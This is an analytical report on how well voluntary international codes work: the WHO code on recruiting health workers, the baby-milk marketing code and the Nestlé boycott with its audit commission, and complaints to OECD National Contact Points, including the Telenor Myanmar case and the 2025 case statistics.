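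Of the 42 respondents, 36 (86%) said the code had not meaningfully affected their country's policies, practices or regulations, and 93% had seen no specific change in their own work. Sixty percent thought their colleagues had not heard of it, and none of the four government respondents reported any awareness among colleagues. Nine said earlier national, regional or professional codes had already brought about the kind of change WHO wanted.

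This is weak evidence on its own. The survey took place eight to ten months after the code's adoption, and eight respondents said it might be too early to judge. Only about one in eight people replied, and no British official did. The article also attributes four answers about changes in recruitment to the British private sector, but its table of respondents lists only one person there. Both authors had worked in the WHO department responsible for the subject, which might have inclined them to favour the code, though their findings are hardly favourable. They argue that people who had never heard of the code were less likely to reply, in which case true awareness was even lower.

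Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016), in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, repeated the survey in 2014. Of 393 people, 44 replied, and the main findings had not changed, which makes lack of time a weaker explanation. Several respondents gave reasons that had more to do with incentives. They said their health systems needed staff, and one American said that employers had more reason to ignore the code than to follow it. A Canadian said the reporting system was flawed because "those who are reporting are not those recruiting". Health ministries report to the WHO, but hospitals and agencies do the recruiting, and in countries without a single national health system the ministry may have little control over them.

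### England's rule for its own hospitals

In 2001, before WHO had a code, England's Department of Health told employers in the National Health Service (NHS) not to recruit actively from a low-income country unless the two governments had an agreement. The department revised its own code in 2004. NHS employers may use only recruitment agencies that comply with it. If an employer suspects an agency of breaking the code, the agency can be investigated. An agency found guilty is removed from the approved list and loses its NHS business. This penalty is serious because the NHS is the country's largest employer, and no court is needed to impose it.

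Recruitment from abroad did fall. International medical graduates made up 74.7% of newly registered doctors in 2003 but only 45.2% in 2007, according to figures that Tam and colleagues cite. In *Does a code make a difference*, Buchan, McPake and colleagues (2009) found that the inflow of nurses dropped considerably after 2002 and that of doctors after 2004, but they concluded that the decline had multiple causes, including weaker demand.

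The English code probably contributed to the decline in the inflow of doctors, but nobody can say how much. The inflow peaked about three years after the first code, so either the code needed its 2004 revision to have much effect on doctors or something else caused the fall. The proportion of doctors from low-income countries also fell. A general decline in demand would not necessarily cause that, because it would reduce recruitment from Australia as well as from Ghana. But Britain had also begun to give European graduates priority for postgraduate medical training, and one of Edge and Hoffman's British respondents thought that this change and the national code together had mattered far more than the WHO code.

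The British code now mirrors WHO's text, and England's "red list" of countries where employers must not actively recruit follows the WHO list. Germany has gone further and prohibits active recruitment from the listed countries by law. These are the clearest cases of governments giving the voluntary code some domestic force. But Britain's rule existed before WHO's text, which can therefore explain only later changes to it.

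Restricting only "active" recruitment leaves a large gap. If a hospital uses an agency to interview nurses in a protected country, that is active recruitment, and the agency risks its NHS business. But the hospital may hire a nurse from the same town who sees the vacancy online and applies directly. The home country loses a nurse either way. The expert group reviewing the WHO code found in 2024 that direct applications accounted for most recruitment from listed countries and involved a substantial number of people. It cited a report from the British register of nurses and midwives. Faster licensing and easier visas can attract applicants as effectively as an agency could, without counting as active recruitment.

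### The review of 2024 to 2026

That expert group had 26 members, 12 of whom represented governments. It started work in March 2024, and WHO published its interim findings in January 2025. The group credited the code with better data on health workers and greater awareness of ethical recruitment. Thirty-six countries reported laws or policies in line with the code's recommendations. But the group found that migration was large and growing even where governments had deliberately aligned their policies with the code. Bilateral agreements had not brought proportionate benefits to the countries that supplied the workers, and the group could not establish how much rich countries were investing in those countries' health workforces.

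At the World Health Assembly in May 2025, several countries asked for enforcement clauses, according to Health Policy Watch's *Countries Call for Enforcement of Code on International Recruitment of Health Workers*. The Assembly sent the interim report to regional consultations instead. On 23 May 2026, members approved the first amendments since 2010. According to WHO (2026), the main amendments extend the code to health professionals who take jobs abroad as care workers, clarify that its recommendations also apply during emergencies, and encourage destination countries to invest jointly with source countries so that both benefit from recruitment.

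The first change closes a gap, because governments had complained that other countries were hiring their practising nurses as care workers. But none of the changes WHO lists creates a penalty or a body to judge breaches. The World Health Professions Alliance, which represents 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists, supported the expert group's recommendations in its *WHPA statement, led by FIP* (2026), but doubted that they would be enough to stem active recruitment. The United States, one of the largest employers of foreign doctors and nurses, did not attend the Assembly, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*.

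### What governments report and what outsiders find

No one can compare a country's answers to FAO with its score from Pitcher's team, because FAO does not reveal which country gave which answer. Leahy (2009), in *Plenty of Blame for Collapsing Fish Stocks*, reports only in general terms that countries claimed to comply while none fully did. Pitcher and his colleagues also noticed in FAO's documents that some countries sent long accounts of their work on research, trade and fish farming, which could draw attention away from their failures under Article 7. Such a report can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true.

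The comparison is a little closer for the recruitment code. In WHO's first reporting round, 37 governments said they had taken steps to implement the code. In the surveys before and after that round, most respondents in four major destination countries saw no significant change that they could attribute to the code. The governments may still have reported truthfully, because the WHO questionnaire measured activity in ministries, while the surveys measured effects further down the health system. A ministry can hold a meeting, publish the code on its website and accurately report a step towards implementation, even if a hospital manager has never heard of the code.

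Missing replies cause a larger uncertainty than dishonest ones might. The 37 governments were 66% of the 56 that replied, but only 19% of WHO's 193 members at the time. If none of the 137 silent governments had acted, the true rate was 19%, and if all of them had,

(37 + 137) / 193 = 90%.

The real figure was probably nearer the lower end, because governments with progress to report have more reason to reply. But the questionnaire alone can't establish where in the range it falls, even if every answer was honest.

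Self-reports are thus reasonable evidence of the laws and policies governments say they have, but poor evidence of what happens on boats or in hospitals. They would be more useful if outsiders could see who had said what. Nine respondents in the 2014 survey wanted regular public reporting on how well individual countries followed the WHO code. Some of the necessary data already exists. Registers of doctors and nurses in destination countries can show where new members trained, so a researcher can count how many nurses came from a protected country last year even if neither government has answered the questionnaire.

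## The baby-milk marketing code: outside monitors and an audit commission

Outsiders can check a marketing code more easily than a code on fishing or recruitment, because advertisements have to reach the public to work. WHO's members adopted a marketing code for baby milk in 1981. Richter (2002), in *Codes in Context*, calls it the first code meant to regulate a single industry internationally. It addresses companies as well as governments directly. Nestlé, the market leader, fought the code, then accepted it during a consumer boycott and set up a commission to hear complaints against itself. This has left an unusually long record of how one powerful company has treated a code that no court enforces.

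### Evidence of harm and the vote

By 1967 only a quarter of babies were breastfeeding when they left the American hospitals where they were born. Breastfeeding was declining in many poorer countries too, while companies advertised formula, dressed salespeople as nurses and sent free supplies to maternity wards. Formula is reasonably safe for a family with clean water, a sterile bottle and enough money. Without these, parents may mix it with contaminated water or dilute it to make the tin last. A mother who has stopped breastfeeding also finds it hard to start again, so free hospital supplies can leave her dependent on a product she cannot afford.

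Richter cites a 1910 Boston study in which bottle-fed babies were six times as likely to die in infancy as breastfed ones. Part of that gap may reflect illness or poverty that also kept mothers from breastfeeding. In the 1980s UNICEF, the UN children's agency, attributed about a million infant deaths a year in developing countries to bottle-feeding, according to Clarkson's *The Taming of Nestle* (1984). UNICEF and WHO now estimate that wider breastfeeding could prevent almost 400,000 child deaths a year, as allAfrica's *Mothers Still Lack Support to Breastfeed, UN Warns* reports. Neither figure measures the harm from marketing, because mothers' jobs, their health and hospital routines also affect how they feed their babies.

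After Senator Edward Kennedy chaired a US Senate hearing in 1978, both he and the industry asked WHO and UNICEF to take up the problem. The two agencies brought together about 150 government, industry and campaign representatives in October 1979, then circulated four drafts of a code. WHO's members could have adopted the code as a regulation, the binding form they use for the International Health Regulations, but WHO's Executive Board unanimously proposed a recommendation instead. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 21 May 1981 by 118 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against, on the Reagan administration's orders.

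### Rules for companies as well as states

WHO's *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (1981) allows the sale of formula but rules out most ways of promoting it. Companies should not advertise it to the public, give mothers samples or offer discount coupons in shops. Their marketing staff should not seek contact with pregnant women or mothers, and should not earn bonuses based on how much formula they sell. Companies should not offer health workers gifts to promote their products. Every tin of infant formula should state that breastfeeding is superior and should not show a picture of a baby.

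Most of these rules are precise enough for a visitor to a shop or clinic to check. The rule on free supplies is much less precise. Companies may donate formula to hospitals for infants who "have to be fed" on it, but may not use the donation to induce sales. Suppose a maternity ward has a hundred births a month and five of the babies cannot breastfeed. The hospital orders formula for forty, and the company sends it free. The code clearly allows the company to donate enough for five. The extra formula will probably create customers, but the company can say that it only filled an order and that doctors decide which babies need formula.

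Under the code, governments should turn its provisions into national law or other suitable measures, and under Article 11.3 companies should make their conduct conform "independently of any other measures taken". This avoids a weakness of the recruitment code, under which health ministries report to WHO but hospitals do the hiring. Addressing companies directly was also practical because the industry was concentrated. Nestlé alone had 40 to 50 percent of the formula market in developing countries, so its decisions could affect mothers in dozens of countries that had passed no law.

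Governments are mainly responsible for monitoring the code, and they report to WHO each year. The code also gives campaign groups and professional bodies the task of reporting violations to companies and the authorities, but nobody has the power to rule on those complaints.

### The boycott and Nestlé's own commission

The campaign against Nestlé started before the code. In August 1973 a British magazine, *New Internationalist*, published an exposé, and the charity War on Want published a longer study in 1974 that identified Nestlé as the main company involved. When a Swiss group translated the study as "Nestlé Kills Babies", Nestlé sued. The court fined the group lightly but advised Nestlé to change its marketing, according to a case study in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners.

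American churches had meanwhile filed shareholder resolutions at American formula companies, with limited effect. On 4 July 1977 the Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT) began a boycott of Nestlé in Minneapolis, demanding that the company stop all promotion of formula in developing countries. The campaign eventually involved about 100 groups in 65 countries.

Nestlé gave way in stages. It promised in 1978 to end mass advertising in developing countries, and in 1981, after opposing the code, it accepted the code's "aim". According to McGraw Hill's business-school case study *Nestle The Infant Formula Controversy*, the company at first waited for governments to pass national codes, but they were slow to act, and only 25 of WHO's 157 members had done so by the end of 1983. Rather than keep waiting, Nestlé sent its marketing staff instructions in February 1982 based on its own reading of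 the code. A delegate from Papua New Guinea told the World Health Assembly that year that the instructions approved practices the code prohibited. INFACT sent people to hospitals, clinics and homes in several countries and reported the violations they found to the press.

Nestlé created its Infant Formula Audit Commission in the spring of 1982. Edmund Muskie, a former US senator and secretary of state, chaired it, and by 1988 its eleven members were doctors, theologians and researchers. According to the archival guide *Action for Corporate Accountability*, INFACT or the wider International Nestlé Boycott Committee would submit an accusation, and the commission would investigate, decide whether the accusation was valid and recommend what Nestlé should do. Nestlé could then follow the recommendation or ignore it.

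Muskie's commission could find that a named company had broken the code in a particular place, whereas UNCTAD's expert group may not judge a particular company and FAO does not reveal which government gave which answer. But the commission dealt only with Nestlé, and only because Nestlé had asked it to.

### UNICEF and the 1984 agreement

By late 1983 the Church of the Brethren and the American Federation of Teachers had left the boycott, apparently convinced that Nestlé was now complying. The remaining 87 members of the boycott committee reduced their case to four demands. They wanted Nestlé to limit free supplies to babies who could not breastfeed, end personal gifts to health workers, correct its literature for mothers and clinics, and put clear warnings on its labels.

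A few days before the committee announced these demands, INFACT's chairman, Doug Johnson, happened to meet a Nestlé executive, Niels Christiansen, on a train from New York to Washington. The two men held most of the twelve secret meetings that followed, and agreed to end the talks if either side leaked details. UNICEF mediated part of the negotiation. Christiansen said its involvement changed both sides' ideas and helped them reach consensus. The two sides announced an agreement on 26 January 1984, and the committee formally ended the boycott in October.

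While the parties worked out the details, both agreed to accept UNICEF's decisions on them as final. This gave UNICEF more authority than a mediator usually has, something close to an arbitrator's, though only over these two parties. UNICEF had helped to write the code, so it was not a disinterested outsider, but its knowledge of the text was probably more useful to the negotiators than strict neutrality would have been.

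The settlement also shows what bargaining can cost. The code applies in every country, but the agreement required Nestlé to follow it only in developing ones, because that had been the boycott's original demand. European campaigners had hoped to win universal application and thought the North Americans had made a separate peace. (A timeline by WABA, the World Alliance for Breastfeeding Action, gives the agreement a wider scope, excluding only Western Europe.)

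### The second boycott and the commission's neutrality

The next dispute was over free supplies of formula. In 1986 the World Health Assembly asked governments to end them in hospitals. Two years later the campaign group Action for Corporate Accountability accused Nestlé of still "dumping" formula on maternity wards and called for a new boycott. A Nestlé spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the company supplied only what hospitals had ordered for women who needed it.

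The Los Angeles Times' *Nestle’s Not ‘Dumping’ Formula, Panel Finds* reports that Muskie's commission investigated and cleared the company. The commission concluded that Nestlé had given free formula only for mothers who needed it and had not meant to promote sales. Muskie added that the 1984 agreement did not require an end to free supplies, and that the Assembly's 1986 request applied only to governments. The campaigners replied that the request clarified the original agreement and that Nestlé should follow it.

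Muskie's position was a defensible reading of the documents. It is less convincing as a way to protect babies, since the Assembly had presumably concluded that nobody could reliably separate the necessary supplies from the rest. The commission compared Nestlé's conduct with what Nestlé had signed, so it could clear the company of a practice that WHO's members wanted to end.

There were good reasons to doubt the commission's neutrality. Nestlé chose and paid for it, and set it up through its Coordination Center for Nutrition, an office that, according to the archival guide, was meant to defuse the controversy and improve the company's image. Multinational Monitor's *Nestle Claiming New Reforms* (1982) reports that Muskie praised Nestlé's willingness to change at a company press conference in October 1982. But Clarkson, who had served on INFACT's advisory board and had no reason to flatter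 the commission, credits both the commission and the campaigners with pressing Nestlé into revising its instructions several times. No other body ruled on the same complaints, so we can't tell how often a neutral one would have decided differently.

A later audit in Pakistan, which Nestlé commissioned and published, suggests that a company-funded audit can still report bad news. In the letter *From the Nutrition Advisor of Save the Children*, Taylor welcomed the decisions to commission and publish it, but thought the findings showed far more systematic abuse than a magazine article about them had implied. Outsiders could debate the findings because Nestlé had published them. Publication may therefore matter more than who pays the auditor, although a company that pays can also decide what the auditor examines.

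The commission did not become a permanent institution. Complaints under the OECD Guidelines, by contrast, go to government offices.

### Which pressure worked

The participants disagreed about what had led Nestlé to change. Christiansen said the boycott had never shown up in the company's sales figures, and credited UNICEF and the churches that had left the boycott. Johnson credited pressure from the boycott and the campaigners' readiness to acknowledge Nestlé's progress. In *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model*, Muskie and Greenwald (1986) called their own commission instrumental in settling the controversy.

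The sales figures are at best weak evidence of the boycott's effect. In 1978 Nestlé hoped to raise the American share of its worldwide sales from 18 to 30 percent by 1982, but in 1983 the share was 19 percent. Clarkson treats this as evidence that the boycott hurt the company, but a company can miss an ambitious target for many reasons.

In 1978, Nestlé promised to stop mass advertising, a year after the boycott began but three years before the code existed and four years before the commission did. So neither the code nor the commission can have caused that promise, though Nestlé may have hoped it would head off regulation. The three American manufacturers provide a rough comparison, because they were subject to the same code but not to a boycott of this size. In 1984, a church campaigner said they supported the code only in words and had made no firm commitments. This too suggests that the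 boycott achieved more than the code alone. However, the evidence comes from the boycott's supporters and concerns commitments more than conduct in clinics.

The code still helped the campaigners by giving them a standard that 118 governments had approved. Before 1981 they could demand only that Nestlé stop promoting formula, and Nestlé could dispute what that meant, but afterwards they could point to a particular label or gift and cite the article it broke. The commission may have contributed most by helping to persuade moderate churches that Nestlé had changed, which gave the company some reward for changing.

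Some practices changed for good. Richter reports that by 2002, formula advertising was less blatant in many developing countries, most labels stated that breastfeeding was superior, and salespeople dressed as nurses had almost disappeared. But free supplies to maternity wards were increasing again in some countries. The British group Baby Milk Action says that Nestlé agreed to stop only 4 of the 130 violations listed in a 2010 monitoring report. This low number could mean that Nestlé ignores complaints or that campaigners count too much as a violation. Companies dispute the evidence. *The International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* reports that in 2003 Nestlé accused Baby Milk Action of confusing ordinary whole milk sold in Argentina with infant formula.

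### Laws since 1981

WHO, UNICEF and the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), an alliance of campaign groups, count the countries that have put the code into law. The number rose from 103 in 2011 to 135 in 2016 (UN News, *Most countries lack adequate laws to protect and promote breastfeeding*). By March 2024 it had reached 146, and those countries accounted for 91 percent of the world's births (Dairy Business MEA, *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations*, 2024). The other 48 WHO members had no such law.

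Strict laws have not spread in the same way. In 2016, 39 countries had laws covering every provision of the code, only two more than in 2011. The Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Global Breastfeeding Scorecard, 2025* reports that 17 percent of countries, or about 33, have laws "substantially aligned" with the code. The two counts use different categories, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that governments have weakened their laws. But most of the growth since 2011 has evidently come from laws that contain only part of the code.

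Marketing also remains widespread. WHO and UNICEF surveyed about 8,500 parents and 300 health workers in eight countries for a report published in 2022. According to TRT World's *Baby formula milk makers still using 'unethical' marketing techniques*, more than half of the parents had seen formula marketing, much of it in breach of the code. Among women, the share was 84 percent in the United Kingdom, 92 percent in Vietnam and 97 percent in China. Across the eight countries, more than a third of the women said a health worker had recommended a particular brand.

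### Scoring the companies

The Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI), a non-profit, scores the largest manufacturers against the code rather than against national law. In 2021 it gave Danone 68 percent and Nestlé 57 percent. Three leading companies in China, Feihe, Mengniu and Yili, scored zero. A boycott by American churches would presumably have little effect on a company whose customers are in China. ATNI warns that its results may not reflect the full efforts of companies that share little information with it.

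Nestlé scored only 21.2 percent in the next index. ATNI's *Nestlé Scorecard BMS Index 2024* (2024) combines an assessment of the company's policies, on which it scored 35.7 percent, with a study of its marketing in five countries, on which it scored 6.6 percent. ATNI found 219 breaches.

| Country | Faulty labels / labels checked | Online breaches | TV and print breaches | Total breaches | Country score |
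|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30 / 30 | 14 | 0 | 44 | 0% |
| Germany | 28 / 28 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 0% |
| Indonesia | 9 / 13 | 54 | 21 | 84 | 0% |
| United States | 5 / 5 | 10 | 2 | 17 | 33% |
| Vietnam | 13 / 13 | 29 | 0 | 42 | 0% |

These scores are coarse. A country with more than 20 breaches gets 0 percent, and one with 11 to 20 gets 33 percent. Nestlé's 6.6 percent is the average of four zeros and one 33. In Germany ATNI found only four advertisements, but the 28 faulty labels were enough on their own for a zero. In the United States every label had a fault too, but ATNI checked only five. A television advertisement counts the same as a label that lacks a sentence about breastfeeding, which is the most common fault on labels. The fall from 57 percent does not show that Nestlé's conduct became worse, because ATNI changed some of its criteria after 2021 and an index covering different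 countries can give a different result.

ATNI also depended on the company for some of its evidence. It worked from photographs of labels, and Nestlé did not supply all the missing ones, so twelve assessments remained incomplete. ATNI left out promotions on Chinese retail websites after Nestlé said it had no contract with the retailers.

None of the 25 television and print advertisements was for infant formula. Twenty-one were for "growing-up milks" for toddlers, two were for follow-up formula, which comes after infant formula, and two promoted a brand. This closely matches Nestlé's policy, which covers ordinary infant formula everywhere, follow-up formula only in countries the company classes as "higher-risk", and growing-up milks nowhere. In 2016 the World Health Assembly extended the code's guidance to milks for children up to age three, but Nestlé has not accepted that extension.

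Nestlé thus seems to keep to the limits it has accepted, at least in television and print, and to advertise just outside them. This is some evidence that the limits affect its conduct, but weaker evidence that mothers see less marketing, because an advertisement for toddler milk can also promote infant formula sold under the same brand.

### Countries with strong laws and countries without

The code has applied in every country since 1981, but only some countries have strict laws. Comparing markets with and without such laws should help separate the effect of law from that of the code. WHO's latest status report, *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), links stronger laws to higher rates of breastfeeding. The WHO office for the Western Pacific finds that countries whose laws are substantially or moderately aligned with the code are more likely to have over half of young infants exclusively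 breastfed.

These comparisons may reflect a selection effect. A government that passes a strict formula law may also pay for maternity leave and train midwives, which also help mothers breastfeed. They also measure breastfeeding rather than marketing, so they cannot show whether companies obeyed the laws. Worldwide, the rate of exclusive breastfeeding in the first six months rose from about 37 percent in 2012 to over 47 percent in 2026. Partial laws spread over roughly the same period, but so did other support for breastfeeding.

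ATNI's comparison of five countries is also inconclusive. Of the five, Nestlé had the fewest breaches in the United States, which has no law putting the code into effect. But Nestlé has less than 5 percent of the American market and sold off its main formula brand there in 2022, so there was less marketing for ATNI to find.

The best evidence that laws have an effect separate from the code's is that companies try to prevent them. According to Richter, Nestlé gave the Russian authorities a draft law that was much weaker than the code and would have let companies advertise to mothers in maternity wards. When Zimbabwe was preparing a strict law, Nestlé threatened to leave the country. Zimbabwe passed the law anyway in May 1998, and Nestlé was still operating there when Richter wrote. A company that already followed the code everywhere would have had little reason to oppose a law with the same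 content, so Nestlé evidently expected the law to restrict it in ways the voluntary code did not.

This history weakens the companies' usual defence, that they obey national law and their own policies. Nestlé said in 1998 that it strictly followed national codes and had encouraged governments to adopt them. It now says in *What is the WHO Code?* that its policy covers every product named in local laws that implement the code and, in higher-risk countries, all formula for babies up to twelve months, including some medical formulas. ATNI confirms that the written policy on ordinary infant formula goes further than weak national laws, and that Nestlé extended it from higher-risk countries to the whole world after the 2021 assessment. ATNI's criticism may have prompted this concession, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

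Nestlé also cites its scores as evidence of good conduct. Vitafoods Insights reports that the company pointed to its second place in ATNI's 2021 index and its "highly compliant" ratings in the Philippines and Mexico. ATNI answered that all nine companies it had assessed were far from following WHO's rules, so Nestlé could rank second and still fall far short of them.

In Australia, formula companies had a voluntary marketing agreement and a committee to hear complaints. WHO and UNICEF did not count the agreement as implementing the code, and Smith (2021) criticised it for leaving out toddler milk. Rivals who agree to restrict their marketing risk breaking competition law, so the companies needed the competition regulator's permission. In February 2025 the regulator refused to renew that permission, and both the agreement and the committee ended, according to the Australian Department of Health's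 *Marketing in Australia of Infant Formulas (MAIF) Complaints Committee*. If Australian companies now start advertising infant formula, the increase will give a rough measure of how much the agreement had restrained them.

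## The OECD Guidelines for multinational companies: mediation by government offices

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises give government offices a task like that of Nestlé's commission, but for nearly every industry. They are non-binding recommendations from governments to companies on human rights, employment, the environment, bribery, consumer protection, taxation and several other subjects. Each of the 52 governments that have accepted the Guidelines must run a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that promotes them and handles complaints against companies. NCPs can mediate and recommend changes. Some also publish determinations, which are findings on whether a company followed the Guidelines. No NCP can fine a company or force it to attend mediation.

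States rarely set up such an extensive system of offices under a non-binding text, and these offices have dealt with hundreds of complaints since 2000. The resulting figures are a fairly good measure of how often the parties reach agreement, but a much weaker measure of whether companies behave differently afterwards.

### From consultation to complaints

Governments adopted the Guidelines on 21 June 1976. At first, they handled disagreements only by consulting each other in an OECD committee, which could discuss what a provision meant but did not rule on a particular company's conduct. The UN General Assembly chose much the same arrangement for competition in 1980. According to the OECD's annual report for 2025, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), governments established NCPs in 1984 to promote the Guidelines and added the complaints procedure in 2000. A 2011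 revision added a chapter on human rights, which soon became the one complainants cited most. A 2023 revision made regular peer reviews of the NCPs compulsory.

Unlike the UN competition principles, the OECD Guidelines allow any person or organisation with a legitimate interest to complain, according to the guide for complainants, *NCP Grievance Mechanism*. The company must operate in or from a country that has accepted the Guidelines, but the alleged harm may have occurred anywhere. NCPs have dealt with problems in more than 110 countries and territories. They can also take up complaints about foreign companies that do business on their territory. For example, France's NCP examined the Chinese-Singaporean clothing retailer Shein.

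Governments may organise their NCPs as they like. Twenty consist of officials from a single ministry, fourteen combine officials with representatives of groups such as business and trade unions, and four are panels of outside experts. In 2025 the network had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff, an average of fewer than two per country. Offices ranged from a tenth of one post to seven posts. Three NCPs still had no written procedure for handling a complaint.

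### Telenor in Myanmar

A complaint about the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor went through almost the entire procedure. Telenor decided to leave Myanmar after the army seized power in February 2021, and agreed to sell its entire subsidiary there to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. On 27 July 2021 the Center for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO) complained to Norway's NCP on behalf of 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar. They alleged that Telenor had not properly assessed the risks of the sale, consulted the people affected or disclosed enough about it. According to the complaint, M1's owners had a history of doing business in authoritarian countries and faced unresolved allegations of corruption and terrorist financing.

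The first of the procedure's five steps is coordination. If a complaint concerns several countries that have accepted the Guidelines, their NCPs agree on which one will lead. Neither Myanmar nor Lebanon has accepted the Guidelines, so the case fell to Norway's NCP.

The NCP then decides, in an initial assessment, whether the issues deserve further examination. Accepting a complaint does not mean the NCP believes it. Norway's NCP accepted this one and moved on to "good offices", a diplomatic term for a neutral party's help in getting opponents to talk. NCPs usually offer mediation at this point, and either side may refuse it.

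Telenor and SOMO reached a memorandum of understanding that provided for an independent study of Myanmar's information and communication technology. They also agreed to explore how to set up an independent "digital security relief mechanism" for people whose digital records might put them at risk. But they disagreed, particularly about this mechanism, and never held a further session to discuss the study.

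In the concluding stage, the NCP publishes a final statement. In the statement it published on 11 December 2025, Norway's NCP found that Telenor had not carried out enough continuing human rights "due diligence", which means finding out what harm a business may cause and dealing with it. The NCP said the company should take an active role in putting things right and recommended that it keep working towards the relief mechanism, with financial and other support. The last step is the follow-up, which the NCP planned for a year after publication.

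The case took 1,598 days from complaint to final statement. Telenor had completed the sale in March 2022, so the finding came far too late to affect who would control the network. The memorandum had committed the parties mainly to studying and exploring, which was probably why both could accept it. They disagreed again when they came to the relief mechanism. Still, the complainants obtained a public finding, which a purely private settlement would not have given them. It came from an office that the Norwegian government had set up, and it was against a company in which the Norwegian state owns most of the shares.

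Telenor's case was slow even for an NCP. Cases that NCPs concluded in 2025 took 883 days on average, about 29 months, although the recommended time is 12 to 14 months. The average in 2024 was over 1,000 days, and it would have been higher if the OECD had not excluded some old cases from New Zealand, whose NCP received eight complaints in 2015 and formally closed them only in 2024.

### Seven agreements from 56 cases

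NCPs closed 56 cases in 2025. They had rejected 26 of them at the initial assessment and accepted 30. The OECD reports that NCPs mediated in 40 percent of the accepted cases and that 25 percent of those mediations led to agreement:

30 accepted cases × 40% = 12 mediations

12 mediations × 25% = 3 agreements

However, the OECD also reports seven agreements for the year, and its other percentages support that higher total. Seven determinations made up 30 percent of the cases that ended without agreement, so about 23 of the 30 cases ended that way and seven ended in agreement. Rounding can't explain the difference between three and seven. Unless one of the figures is wrong, four agreements came about without a mediation that the OECD counted.

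The main text of the report doesn't reconcile the two figures, and the outcomes of individual cases are in a separate data annex. The 2024 figures may explain the difference. The OECD's report on that year, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*, also gives a total of seven, but only four agreements came from cases in which the OECD knew that mediation had taken place. In two other cases, the parties settled outside the NCP process. The OECD probably counted those settlements in its total, and may have done the same in 2025.

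A complaint about the online retailer Temu in Ireland ended in such a settlement. According to the Ireland National Contact Point's *Final Statement*, the parties reached agreement outside the procedure and the complainant withdrew. An NCP's contribution to an agreement like this is hard to judge, because the company may have negotiated in response to the complaint or might have settled anyway.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
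|---|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | 44 | 52 | 56 |
| Accepted cases among them | about 29 | about 30 | 30 |
| Mediations behind the agreement rate | 11 | 7 | about 12 |
| Agreements after mediation | 8 (73%) | 4 (57%) | about 3 (25%) |
| Company refused mediation, as a share of cases without agreement | 64% | 56% (later 59%) | 39% |
| NCP issued a determination, as a share of cases without agreement | 36% | 22% (later 12%) | 30% |

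The rate of agreement after mediation fell from 73 percent in 2023 to 57 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025, but these percentages are based on very few cases. One more agreement in 2024 would have raised that year's rate to 71 percent, almost the same as in 2023. The fall from 2023 to 2025 is harder to attribute to chance, because a gap that wide would occur only about 4 percent of the time if agreement had been equally likely in both years. However, the OECD considered the 2023 rate particularly high, so a comparison that starts there exaggerates the decline.

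The mix of companies in mediation may also have changed. Refusal by the company accounted for 39 percent of the cases without agreement in 2025, down from 64 percent two years before. If reluctant companies now attend, a smaller share of mediations will succeed, even if the mediators are just as good. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the number of agreements after mediation also fell, from eight to about three, even though more companies took part and the number of accepted cases hardly changed.

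In its report on 2024, the OECD also says that when the parties engaged in good faith, only 19 percent of cases failed to produce an agreement. That is more flattering than the failure rate for all known mediations that year, which was 43 percent (three of seven). The OECD doesn't explain in the report how it decided who had engaged in good faith. If it counted a company's refusal to compromise as bad faith, a low failure rate would be almost guaranteed.

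For someone deciding whether to complain, the share of all closed cases that end in agreement matters more than the share of mediations that do. Seven of the 56 closed cases, or one in eight, ended in agreement. The chances also depend on who complains. NCPs accepted 86 percent of the closed cases from non-governmental organisations, 63 percent of those from trade unions and 39 percent of those from individuals. The OECD thinks individuals may have trouble building a viable case and may not understand what an NCP can do.

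### What happens after a case closes

The parties may agree on less than the Guidelines recommend, or the company may not keep its promises. Outsiders often cannot check, because many agreements are confidential.

A Swiss case shows that mediation can produce an agreement without ensuring compliance. In April 2023 an international federation of food and hotel workers' unions filed a complaint about Lombard Odier, a Swiss bank that had invested in a hotel operator. It accused the operator of dismissing strikers and violating other union rights, and said the bank should have examined its investment more carefully. Mediation led to an agreement in less than a year. The bank and the federation made a joint commitment on human rights, and the bank promised to take part in a proposal to bring other investors together and press the hotel company to follow the Guidelines. The case was a complete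 success by the usual measure, but any change for the strikers depended on the hotel company, which had made no commitments.

The OECD has little information on what companies do after a case ends. In 2025, National Contact Points (NCPs) reported following up on their recommendations in six cases. They found that companies had carried out all the recommendations in two cases and none in two others. In the remaining two, the NCPs repeated the parties' views without drawing a conclusion. The rate of full implementation was therefore between 33 and 67 percent, depending on the two undecided cases.

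Even that wide range may not apply to other cases. NCPs had planned to follow up 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but they did only six follow-ups in 2025. Companies that have made progress are probably more willing to answer a follow-up letter. The figures also cover only recommendations that NCPs made to companies, so they don't show whether companies keep the agreements they reach in mediation.

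Even full implementation would not prove that the complaint caused the change. France's NCP noted that Shein had made efforts to formalise a sustainability policy after two French members of parliament complained about the company in June 2023. The complaint may have contributed, but a large retailer facing criticism from politicians has other reasons to write such a policy. There may also be a selection effect, since the companies that settle were probably the most willing to change. A fairer test would compare companies that faced accepted complaints with similar companies that faced complaints NCPs rejected for formal reasons, such as the complainant's lack of standing. Finding enough good matches would take a long time, because NCPs accept about 30 cases a year across many industries.

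### Whether a public finding brings companies to the table

Only seven NCPs issued determinations in the cases that closed between 2023 and 2025. They usually do so when a company refuses to take part or talks fail. All seven determinations in 2025 went against the company. NCPs may not issue a determination when they find nothing wrong, so this doesn't necessarily show bias against companies.

Supporters of determinations argue that mediation needs some pressure behind it. When an NCP does not make determinations, a company that ignores it risks little more than a final statement that it declined to talk. A company that knows the NCP will examine the complaint anyway has a reason to attend and give its side. Opponents argue that people speak openly in mediation only if nobody will later use what they say against them. A company that expects a public finding may stay away or send lawyers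 who admit nothing.

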